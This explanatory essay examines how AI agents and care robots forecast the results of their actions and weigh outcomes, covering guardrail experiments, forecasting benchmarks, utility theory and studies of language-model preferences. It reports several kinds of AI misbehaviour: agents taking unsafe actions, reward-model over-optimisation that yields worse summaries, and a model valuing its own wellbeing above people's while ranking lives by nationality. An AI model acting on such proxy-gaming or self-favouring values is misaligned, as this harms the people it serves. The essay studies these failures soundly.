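| Acting model | Digital: none | Digital: optional | Digital: required | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
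| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Required checking made all four models safer in the digital tasks, but GLM's task completion score fell from 85.7 to 77.3 and GPT-5.6-Terra's from 89.8 to 85.2. In the household tasks, only Gemini improved. Compared with no prediction, required checking used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) in the digital tasks and about 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

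The smaller differences in the table may be chance variation. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the optional predictor in the household tasks, yet its score fell from 27.5 to 22.0, so the predictions can't have caused the drop. In separate runs without a predictor, Qwen's score on the digital tasks varied between 76.8 and 78.8.

Zhao and colleagues tampered with the forecasts to test whether agents were using the forecasts' content. When they replaced the explanation of each risk with irrelevant text, with Qwen as the agent in the digital tasks, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and the completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Four of their five kinds of tampering damaged only the explanation and left the verdict of "risky" or "safe" intact, so the guardrail kept blocking the same kinds of action, but the agent had less help in finding an alternative.

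The fifth kind reversed the verdict, so the guardrail blocked actions it had predicted to be safe and allowed those it had predicted to be risky. Qwen then had its highest safety score, 90.1, but its completion score was 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score is hard to interpret without a completion score.

The researchers also ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the actual result instead of forecasting it. This raised Gemini's safety score to 82.4, from 72.2 with ordinary required checking, but slightly lowered Qwen's and GLM's. Violations continued because the copy shows only what one action does, and the problem may come from a later action.

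A correct forecast can fail to prevent an unsafe action. In one household run, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and suggested switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predictor still noted the live strip but rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The agent poured, and the run failed its safety check.

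Accurate forecasts don't guarantee better choices, even when safety isn't the aim. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that work with images and text try out actions in an exact copy of the environment. The tasks included navigation, moving objects with a robot arm and two grid puzzles. On average, six models did worse with the copy available, two did slightly better and one was unchanged. Requiring the models to simulate before acting lowered performance further.

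Some models rarely used the copy, while one used it in almost every task and still did worse. Many got stuck in loops, planning repeatedly without moving. Others simulated only the action they already favoured. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several options and comparing them, which the e-puck's consequence engine did automatically. Runs with more simulations failed more often, but that doesn't show that simulating caused the failures, since harder tasks may lead to both more simulation and more failure. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, so later models may do better.

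### Calibration and the Brier score

Calculating an expected value requires a probability, which a label like "risky" or "safe" doesn't provide. A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If it gives each of 100 actions a 20 percent chance of causing harm, about 20 of them should turn out to be harmful.

A common measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

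Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose that a ward has ten patients, four of them frail, and that two of the frail patients fall. (The numbers are invented.)

| Forecast | Calibrated? | Brier score |
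|---|---|---|
| 20% for everyone | Yes | 0.16 |
| 50% for the frail patients, 0% for the rest | Yes | 0.10 |
| 100% for the frail patients, 0% for the rest | No | 0.20 |
| 0% for everyone | No | 0.20 |

The first forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a robot decide whom to steady. The second is better because it also separates patients who are likely to fall from those who aren't, an ability called discrimination. The third picks out exactly the same patients as the second, but it is so overconfident that it scores as badly as a forecast that nobody will fall.

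The Brier score can still mislead when harm is rare. If 5 percent of actions are risky, a predictor that always gives a probability of 0 scores 0.05, which looks excellent because a perfect score is 0. One that always gives 5 percent scores 0.0475. A predictor has to score below 0.0475 to show that it can tell risky actions from safe ones.

### Forecasting world events

Language models have improved quickly at forecasting elections, prices, conflicts and other public events. ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In an early comparison by the institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). In its later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on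 Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters led by 0.017, and the trend pointed to parity in November 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several language models. The test for a difference between it and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 on different questions, so the comparison uses a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and plans a new round with human forecasters this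 autumn.

Good Judgment's main objection in *Not So Fast* is that the human baseline is old. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is sound. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, it adds that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions and that entrants can copy live prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

About half of the argument over parity concerns questions taken from markets and forecasting platforms. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared entrants with the market price they were given with each question. By 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters had scored worse than that price, and none had reliably beaten it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. An entrant can therefore do well on these questions by copying the market price without adding any information,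 but a machine considering its own next action has no such price to copy.

*AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly live tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Bots lost to professional forecasters in all four, though one loss was small enough to be chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs the tournaments, still rated the professionals ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

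In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI company says forecasting contests involving AI are closer to exhibition matches than strict comparisons. He attributes the bots' success mainly to research. For one question, the company's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. He also reports that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability.

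The questions in all of these contests are about events that haven't happened yet, because a model tested on past events may have been trained on the answers or may find them while searching.

### Forecasting the effect of one's own action

Forecasts of an action's results are harder to check than forecasts of who will win an election. An election forecast can be scored once the votes are counted, but when a forecast compares several actions, only one of them ever happens, so the predicted results of the others can't be observed.

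Suppose the care robot estimates that an unsteady patient has a 10 percent chance of falling if it carries on and a 2 percent chance if it stops. If it stops in 100 such cases and about two patients fall, that supports the 2 percent estimate but doesn't test the 10 percent one. If the true chance of a fall when it carries on were only 3 percent, stopping would not be worth the delay. The robot would still stop every time, so it would never get the data to correct its estimate. Its forecasts for the actions it took could be very well calibrated even though its decisions were wrong.

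The robot also changes the outcomes it predicts. If it warns that a patient is about to fall and a nurse catches her, the warning looks like a false alarm. A forecaster outside the situation, such as an entrant in the Metaculus Cup, rarely has this problem.

Forecasting tournaments can come closer to measuring how reliably an action's results can be forecast by asking conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. If they lose, the forecast that assumed they would win gets no score. The same article reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts expected gradual improvement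 and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

Even a perfect forecast of the chance of a crash given a Democratic win may not show how the win would affect that chance, because a confounder such as a weak economy could make both more likely. A decision-maker needs the chance of a crash if an intervention caused the win, written P(crash | do(Democratic win)).

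Randomized experiments avoid both problems, since chance assigns the action and both options occur. They also let researchers score a model's forecasts of effects. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and at 0.90 in studies that were unpublished and so could not have been in its training data. This is strong evidence that a language model can foresee some effects of some actions.

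But a correlation measures whether larger predicted effects go with larger real ones. Predictions that were all double the real effects would have a perfect correlation, yet a machine that used them to weigh a benefit against a harm could easily choose wrongly. The experiments also measured how large groups answered questions soon after reading something, which is very different from measuring what happens over months when an agent changes a company's records. In the ward, a robot could learn more about its effects by choosing at random when two actions seem about equally good, but a hospital would not let it do this with a patient who seemed likely to fall.

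### Predicting individual lives

Experiments usually measure an average effect. Forecasting how one person's life will go is much harder, as Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) found in the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of variables collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

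The organizers measured how much each team reduced the average squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. The best entries reduced it by about 20 percent for grades and material hardship, and by only about 5 percent for the other four outcomes. Complex machine learning did little better than a simple model with four variables. If 6 percent of families face eviction, for example, predicting a 6 percent chance for every family gives a Brier score of 0.056, and a 5 percent reduction lowers it only to about 0.054.

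These were 2020 methods, and the data had gaps. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They concluded that much of the unpredictability would remain even with more data and better algorithms, partly because important events happen after the data collection ends. Richer records do help with some outcomes. Savcisens and colleagues trained a model on detailed Danish health and work records that predicted who would die within four years better than earlier methods did (*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, 2023).

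An action's average effects can be estimated even when forecasts of individual lives are poor. In the ward records, stopping cut the chance of a fall among unsteady patients from 20 to 10 percent, although nobody could say which patients it kept from falling. A robot that chooses by expected value can still use those two figures. But it needs to know whether its patient resembles those in the records, and a new drug or a different ward could make the old figures wrong.

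## In what unit can good and bad results be measured?

The care robot's designer scored a fall at −50 and a delay at −2. The designer can't get those figures from ward records, and they mean something only if there is a rule for choosing them.

### What a utility number means

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out such a rule. It starts from preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms, which in plain words are:

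1. Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of C.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse than B.

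If someone's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can give every outcome a number so that they always prefer the prospect with the higher expected value. These numbers are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

The theorem gives meaning to the scores in the care robot example, where no injury counted 0, a bruise −5 and a broken hip −230. A patient with those utilities is indifferent between getting a bruise for certain and taking a 1 in 46 chance of a broken hip, because 230/46 = 5. If the highest chance she would accept in place of the bruise is 1 in 100, the bruise should score −2.3. The theorem doesn't cover a patient who would accept a bruise to avoid any chance of a broken hip, however small, because her preferences violate continuity.

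The scale has no natural zero or unit. Anyone can add a constant to all the numbers, or multiply them all by a positive constant, without changing a single choice:

| Scale | No injury | Bruise | Broken hip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −5 | −230 |
| Add 230 | 230 | 225 | 0 |
| Then divide by 230 | 1 | 0.978 | 0 |

Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. On all three scales, the step from no injury to a broken hip is 46 times as large as the step from no injury to a bruise.

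This freedom causes trouble as soon as there are two people. Suppose the robot has one spare blanket, which would raise Ann's utility from 0.5 to 0.6 and Ben's from 0.5 to 0.7. If the robot maximises total utility, it should give the blanket to Ben. But Ann's choices fit a scale three times as large equally well, and on that scale her utility rises from 1.5 to 1.8, so she should get the blanket. Neither person's choices can show which pair of scales is right.

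A designer could score each person's worst possible outcome as 0 and best as 1. But if Ann's outcomes range from no dessert to dessert, and Ben's from severe pain to relief, this scale treats her dessert as equal to his relief.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities anyway. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version has three premises. The first is that the ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person satisfies the four axioms, and the second is that the moral ranking of prospects does too. The third, called ex-ante Pareto, is that a prospect is at least as good overall if it is at least as good for everyone, and better if it is also better for someone. It follows that moral value is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

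The proof for Ann and Ben gives each of them a utility scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and sets the moral scale to 0 when both are at their worst and 1 when both are at their best. Let *w* be the moral value when Ann is at her best and Ben at his worst, and *v* the moral value when Ben is at his best and Ann at her worst. We want to find the moral value *x* of an outcome that gives Ann utility *a* and Ben utility *b*.

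1. Suppose Ben is at his worst. Giving Ann *a* is as good for her as a chance *a* of her best outcome, and Ben is unaffected, so this is worth *aw*. Similarly, giving Ben *b* while Ann is at her worst is worth *bv*.
2. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann *a* and Ben *b*, and tails leaves both at their worst. In the second, heads gives only Ann her share, and tails gives only Ben his.
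3. Each person faces the same chances in both tosses, so by ex-ante Pareto the tosses are equally good.
4. Therefore ½x = ½aw + ½bv, which gives x = wa + vb.

The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Ben.

People who care about equality can reject step 3. If *a* and *b* are the same, the first toss always leaves Ann and Ben equally well off, while the second always leaves one worse off than the other. Others reject the independence axiom for the moral ranking. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that when one dose could save either of two people, tossing a coin is fairer than giving it to one of them directly. But if both results are equally good, the axioms imply that the coin toss is no better than giving the dose directly.

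Amartya Sen accepts the theorem's premises but questions what it is adding up. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, explains that on Sen's view the utility theory is ordinal, meaning that only the ranking has significance, whereas utilitarianism needs utilities that measure amounts. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, reports that the statistician Leonard Savage similarly warned in 1954 against confusing the theory's utilities with the older notion of utility in situations without risk.

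Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.47. If one has 10 and the other 0, the total is only 3.16. Harsanyi's theorem would then rank the equal outcome higher, while utilitarianism would rank the two equally because total well-being is the same. The view that gains to people who are worse off matter more is called prioritarianism. Utilitarianism follows from the theorem only if utility rises in a straight line with well-being, so that 5 units for certain is as good for a person as an even chance of 10 or nothing. The philosopher John Broome finds this implausible at first sight, since most people would prefer the safe option.

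In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that "amount of well-being" has a precise meaning of its own that utility could fail to match. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this kind of reply with boxes. It may be obvious which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. If amounts of well-being are equally vague, we may choose to define them by utility. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead add assumptions to the theorem to support a utilitarian reading.

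The theorem also does not determine the weights. Treating people impartially means using the same scale for everyone, so designers need a measure that can establish when Ann and Ben are equally well off.

### The measures available

The simplest measure is the number of lives saved, which requires only a count of deaths. Its main defect is that it ignores how long each life is extended, so giving someone another week counts the same as giving them another fifty years. It also leaves out nonfatal injuries, such as a broken hip.

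Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. They multiply each year of life by a quality weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. One way to find the weights is the time trade-off. If people judge ten years in some condition to be as good as eight healthy years, the condition's weight is 0.8. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this assumes each extra year of life adds the same amount of value. Another way is the person trade-off, in which respondents judge how many people would have to receive one benefit to match one person receiving a different benefit. This assumes that benefits to different people should be summed.

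The most serious complaint against QALYs is that they can discriminate against disabled people. If a year lived with a lasting disability has a weight of 0.7, forty more years of life count as 28 QALYs for a person with that disability and 40 for someone in full health.

Disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, measure the years of healthy life lost to illness and early death. A death 20 years early counts as 20 DALYs, and living ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as 2. Researchers use DALYs to compare diseases across countries, but critics object that they value a year lived with a disability less than a year in full health. The number of years lost to an early death also depends on the lifespan researchers use as the standard.

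Economists often use willingness to pay, which they infer from surveys or from choices such as taking a dangerous job for higher wages. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they accept $10 million for one expected death. This method measures safety, time and comfort in money, but the amounts depend on people's wealth. A rich patient may offer more to avoid a short wait than a poor patient can offer for pain relief.

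Life satisfaction is measured by asking people to rate their lives, usually from 0 to 10. This lets them decide what matters, but one person's 7 may be another's 5. People also get used to bad conditions, so their ratings may not reflect how bad those conditions are. And the scale doesn't show at which rating a life is no better than being dead, which a designer needs to know to compare a longer life with a happier one.

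Finally, a designer can count satisfied preferences, inferred from what people choose or say they want. But preferences can rest on mistakes. A patient may want to walk to the bathroom alone because she doesn't know that her new medicine makes her dizzy. Preferences can also concern things that never affect the person's own life, such as what happens to a stranger. A list of what Ann and Ben each want also doesn't show whose preferences are stronger.

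### A rescue that divides the measures

Suppose a machine can save either one person who would live 60 more healthy years, or three people who would each live 10 more years at a quality of 0.8. If we count lives, saving the three is better. In quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the one person gains 60 and the three gain 3 × 10 × 0.8 = 24 in total, so saving the one is better. This would be true even if the group had seven people, who would gain 56 QALYs.

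To see what life satisfaction implies, suppose the one person would rate their life at 5 and each of the three at 8. (The ratings are invented.) The total depends on where the scale puts a life no better than death:

| Measure | One person | Three people | Saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 1 | 3 | The three |
| QALYs | 60 | 24 | The one |
| Life satisfaction, with 0 as bad as death | 300 | 240 | The one |
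| Life satisfaction, with 4 as bad as death | 60 | 120 | The three |

Discounting can also change the choice. At 3 percent a year, saving the one yields 27.7 QALYs and saving the three yields 20.5, so the machine still saves the one. At 6 percent, the totals are 16.2 and 17.7, so it saves the three.

### Learning utilities from pairs of choices

A designer who doesn't want to pick a measure can show people pairs of outcomes and ask which is better. The most common way to turn their answers into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, write as

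P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the score of outcome *i*, and a computer finds the scores that best fit the answers. If people choose A over B 75 percent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and A's score is higher than B's by ln 3, or about 1.1. If they also choose B over C 75 percent of the time, the model multiplies the odds to get 9 to 1 and predicts that people will choose A over C 90 percent of the time.

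Adding 5 to every score leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so these scores also lack a natural zero. Their unit is based on how reliably people choose one option over another. If 99 percent of people prefer $20 to $10, the two scores differ by 4.6. If 75 percent would rather save Ann's sight than Ben's leg, the scores differ by only 1.1, though far more is at stake. The scores also don't reflect how strongly each person prefers an option. Suppose 60 people choose A and 40 choose B. The scores are the same whether the 60 slightly prefer A and A would ruin the 40, or B would ruin the 60 and the 40 slightly prefer B.

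Nevertheless, the method can cover far more outcomes than a person could score by hand. To set the weights used in DALYs, Salomon and colleagues (2012) asked more than 30,000 people which of two described people was healthier. They needed a second kind of question to anchor the weights between full health and death, because these comparisons alone couldn't do that.

*The Moral Machine experiment* by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) was the best-known early attempt to collect moral choices this way. Visitors to a website decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill, and the site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though this last preference was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The experiment recorded what volunteers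 chose when every death was certain, which is rarely true on a road. Their choices also couldn't settle what a car should do. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already rejected choosing victims by age in 2017.

### The preferences of language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They put each pair to a model 20 times, ten times in each order, so a model that always picks the first option comes out as indifferent. They used 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

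They fitted a relative of the Bradley–Terry model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

P(x beats y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted the preferred option in 92.0 percent of new pairs for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3 percent for a program that answered at random. The utilities fitted larger models better, and circular preferences among three outcomes fell below 1 percent for the largest. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

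The most disturbing results concerned human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked about saving different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

"Utility Engineering" calculates that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, based on the numbers of lives to which the model assigns equal utility. The model also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American when both were measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). It may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly.

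The curve makes such ratios sensitive to small errors. If two countries have the same *a*, the ratio is e raised to the power (difference in *b*)/*a*. To use invented values, if *a* is 0.5, a difference of 1.15 in *b* gives a ratio of 10, and a difference of 0.35 gives 2. The 92 percent accuracy doesn't rule out such errors, because it measures only which outcome wins and not the size of the difference.

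The question is also ambiguous, because the model must choose which state of the world it prefers without being told what happens to the people in the other option. When a reader of the paper reran the test and stated in each option which group lived and which died, GPT-4o's ratio of American to Japanese lives fell from about 6 to about 1.7. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that models can assume different background states of the world, which makes their utilities hard to compare. They report that utilities stayed consistent when they changed the language, labels and phrasing, but this is better evidence for the ranking than for the size of the ratios.

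They also tried to change the preferences by training a small model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. After training, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6 percent of test questions, up from 73.2 percent. A language model played the citizens, so the test showed that training can change the utilities, but not that real citizens would endorse the result.

### Are these preferences stable?

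Chawla and colleagues looked for inconsistencies that no single ranking could explain, even with random errors. They asked seven openly available models to choose between the items in every pair from sets of 50, including people from the Moral Machine dilemmas. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Across all the models and sets of items, such inconsistencies were stronger than chance could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

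They suggest that a model combines several internally consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. On the Moral Machine items, their method found the equivalent of about one ranking for Gemma 4 31B, nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B and between two and three for the human data. Two users who each get a single answer could therefore get answers based on different rankings. But the method also found several rankings when some models compared the populations of American cities, where only one ranking is correct. Some of the apparent variety in moral values may also come from models using different shortcuts to reach an answer.

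Asking a model for dollar amounts exposes other inconsistencies. If it estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran tests of this kind and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the answers. This is a problem for an assistant that estimates what its user wants by asking a language model for prices.

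The way a choice is presented can also affect the answer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tests 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards. When the options' labels changed from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y", most models' choices were close to perfectly stable for the main time spans, but several model families were less stable at others. According to research reviewed in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), combining many comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model gives more reliable rankings than asking for ratings directly. Averaging in this way can make the ranking more stable even if individual answers still vary.

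Even a consistent ranking may not motivate a model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 percent of new choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8 percent, so the judges could detect better work.

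This result limits what we can infer about a model's goals from its utilities. It is less relevant to a machine that uses its rankings to choose, since such a machine only has to pick the higher-ranked outcome, not work harder for it. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice about donations did follow their stated preferences.

### When the score rises and the results get worse

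A learned score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) documents what can happen when a system maximizes such a score. People compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores new summaries by predicting how much people would like them. They then trained a language model to write summaries with high scores.

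With a little of this training, people liked the summaries more. With much more training, the reward model predicted that people would like them even better, but people actually liked them less and less, until higher scores went with worse summaries.

The reward model had learned from ordinary summaries, and heavy training pushed the summary-writing model toward strange ones that the reward model had never learned to judge. Suppose a machine picks the plan with the highest score out of 1,000. For 990 of them, the true values run from 0 to 10 and the score is accurate to within 1 point. The other ten are unlike anything people compared. Each is worth −20, and its score can be wrong by up to 40 points in either direction. If just one of these is overrated by more than 31 points, it will outscore all 990 ordinary plans, and the machine will pick a plan worth −20. A random pick would do better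 99% of the time.

Searching harder makes this worse because it finds more plans that the score overrates. Stiennon and colleagues limited the damage by penalizing the writing model for moving too far from its original style, though someone has to choose that limit.

### Should benefits to different people be summed?

Some philosophers object to adding up different people's gains and losses at all, however good the scores are. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagines six people who will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives everyone an even chance. He argues that if the five died, each would lose a life, as David would, but nobody would suffer a loss five times as bad as David's.

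One reply is to ask what the six would want if none of them knew which person they were. Saving the five gives each a 5 in 6 chance of living, while flipping a coin gives each a 1 in 2 chance. Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning in a second argument for utilitarianism, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the impartial-observer theorem. Taurek can answer that David knows who he is, and that saving the five gives him no chance.

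John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. A person can reasonably accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person gets the pain and the benefit. When Ann loses 10 so that Ben can gain 11, Ann gets nothing in return. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that his theorem starts from what is good for each person separately and never treats society as one large person, but the theorem still permits the trade if Ann and Ben have equal weights. Rawls's alternative, that inequalities should benefit the worst off, concerns a society's basic institutions, so it gives little direct guidance to a robot choosing between two patients.

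In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes while millions are watching. If his pain counts as −10,000 and the interruption counts as −0.01 for each viewer, a machine that adds up these values will leave him there if more than a million people are watching. Scanlon would free him, because no single viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as his.

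Comparing complaints one at a time seems to commit Scanlon to flipping a coin to decide whom to save, as Taurek would, even when one group is larger. Scanlon replies that one stranger's claim balances another's, but a second person on one side should break the tie. Otherwise, the rescuer treats her as if she weren't there. Michael Otsuka objects that her claim tips the balance only when combined with the claim of the person beside her, which is a form of summing.

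Alastair Norcross defends adding up small benefits by pointing to speed limits. A higher limit saves many drivers a few minutes and causes some deaths, yet few people want the limit set as low as possible. A follower of Scanlon can reply that each driver takes a small risk for their own convenience, whereas Jones, in Scanlon's example, suffers for other people's benefit.

Some philosophers take a middle position and add up only claims that are close enough in strength. On this view, enough lost legs can outweigh a death, and enough lost fingers can outweigh those legs, but no number of lost fingers can outweigh a death. These judgments violate transitivity, so a machine that followed them in every pairwise choice couldn't represent its values with a utility function.

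## How should probability and value be combined?

Suppose the care robot's designer has chosen a utility scale, and the robot can help a patient in two ways. The first is worth 2 for certain. The second has a 0.8 chance of being worth 4 and a 0.2 chance of being worth −2. The second option has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2.8, so a robot that maximizes expected value chooses it.

Maximin, the rule that picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, selects the sure 2, since the gamble could end at −2. It would do so even if the chance of −2 were one in a billion, because it ignores probabilities. That makes it usable when nobody can estimate them, but hard to follow in everyday life. In an example Harsanyi gave in 1975, someone has to choose between a dull job in New York and a much better one in Chicago. The flight to Chicago could crash, so maximin selects the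 New York job. But staying could also end in a fatal accident, so both options may have the same worst case once every outcome is listed, and then maximin can't choose between them. Geisslinger and colleagues' vehicle planner used maximin for only one part of its score.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule between these two in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). For a gamble with two outcomes, where *p* is the chance of the better one,

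risk-weighted value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

The function *r* represents an attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the expected value. If r(p) = p², the gamble is worth −2 + 0.64 × 6 = 1.84, which is also the average result of running it twice and keeping only the worse of the two outcomes.

| Rule | Sure option | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 2 | 2.8 | Gamble |
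| Maximin | 2 | −2 | Sure option |
| Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² | 2 | 1.84 | Sure option |

Whether a robot needs such a rule depends on what the numbers measure. If they are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, worked out from the patient's choices between gambles, they already include her dislike of risk, and adjusting them for risk again would count it twice. If they measure something else, such as days of recovery, she may reasonably prefer the sure option even though the gamble has the higher average.

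The usual objection is that risk-weighting violates the independence axiom and makes plans unstable. Suppose a coin is tossed first, and heads gives 4 whatever the robot does, while tails leaves it with the original choice between a sure 2 and the gamble. Planning to take the sure option after tails gives an even chance of 4 or 2, which is worth 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5 if r(p) = p². Planning to gamble gives a 0.9 chance of 4 and a 0.1 chance of −2, which is worth −2 + 0.81 × 6 = 2.86. So the robot plans to gamble, but if the coin lands tails, it switches to the sure option. Defenders of Buchak's view can reply that someone who cares about the whole spread of outcomes will judge the whole plan differently from its last step, and that the robot could commit to its plan.

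### When other people bear the risk

When a robot takes a risk with a patient, the patient bears any loss. Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that how a machine should treat risk depends on whom it acts for. A machine that stands in for an individual, such as a driver or a nurse, should treat risk as that person would on reflection, and people are often risk averse. A machine that stands in for a designer or regulator, who controls many machines at once, should be risk neutral, because this almost certainly gives better total results.

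If 100 robots each face the choice above and all take the sure option, the total is 200. If they all gamble, the total averages 280 and falls below 200 less than once in 1,000 tries. This assumes the outcomes are independent. If all the robots have the same faulty sensor, they may all fail together.

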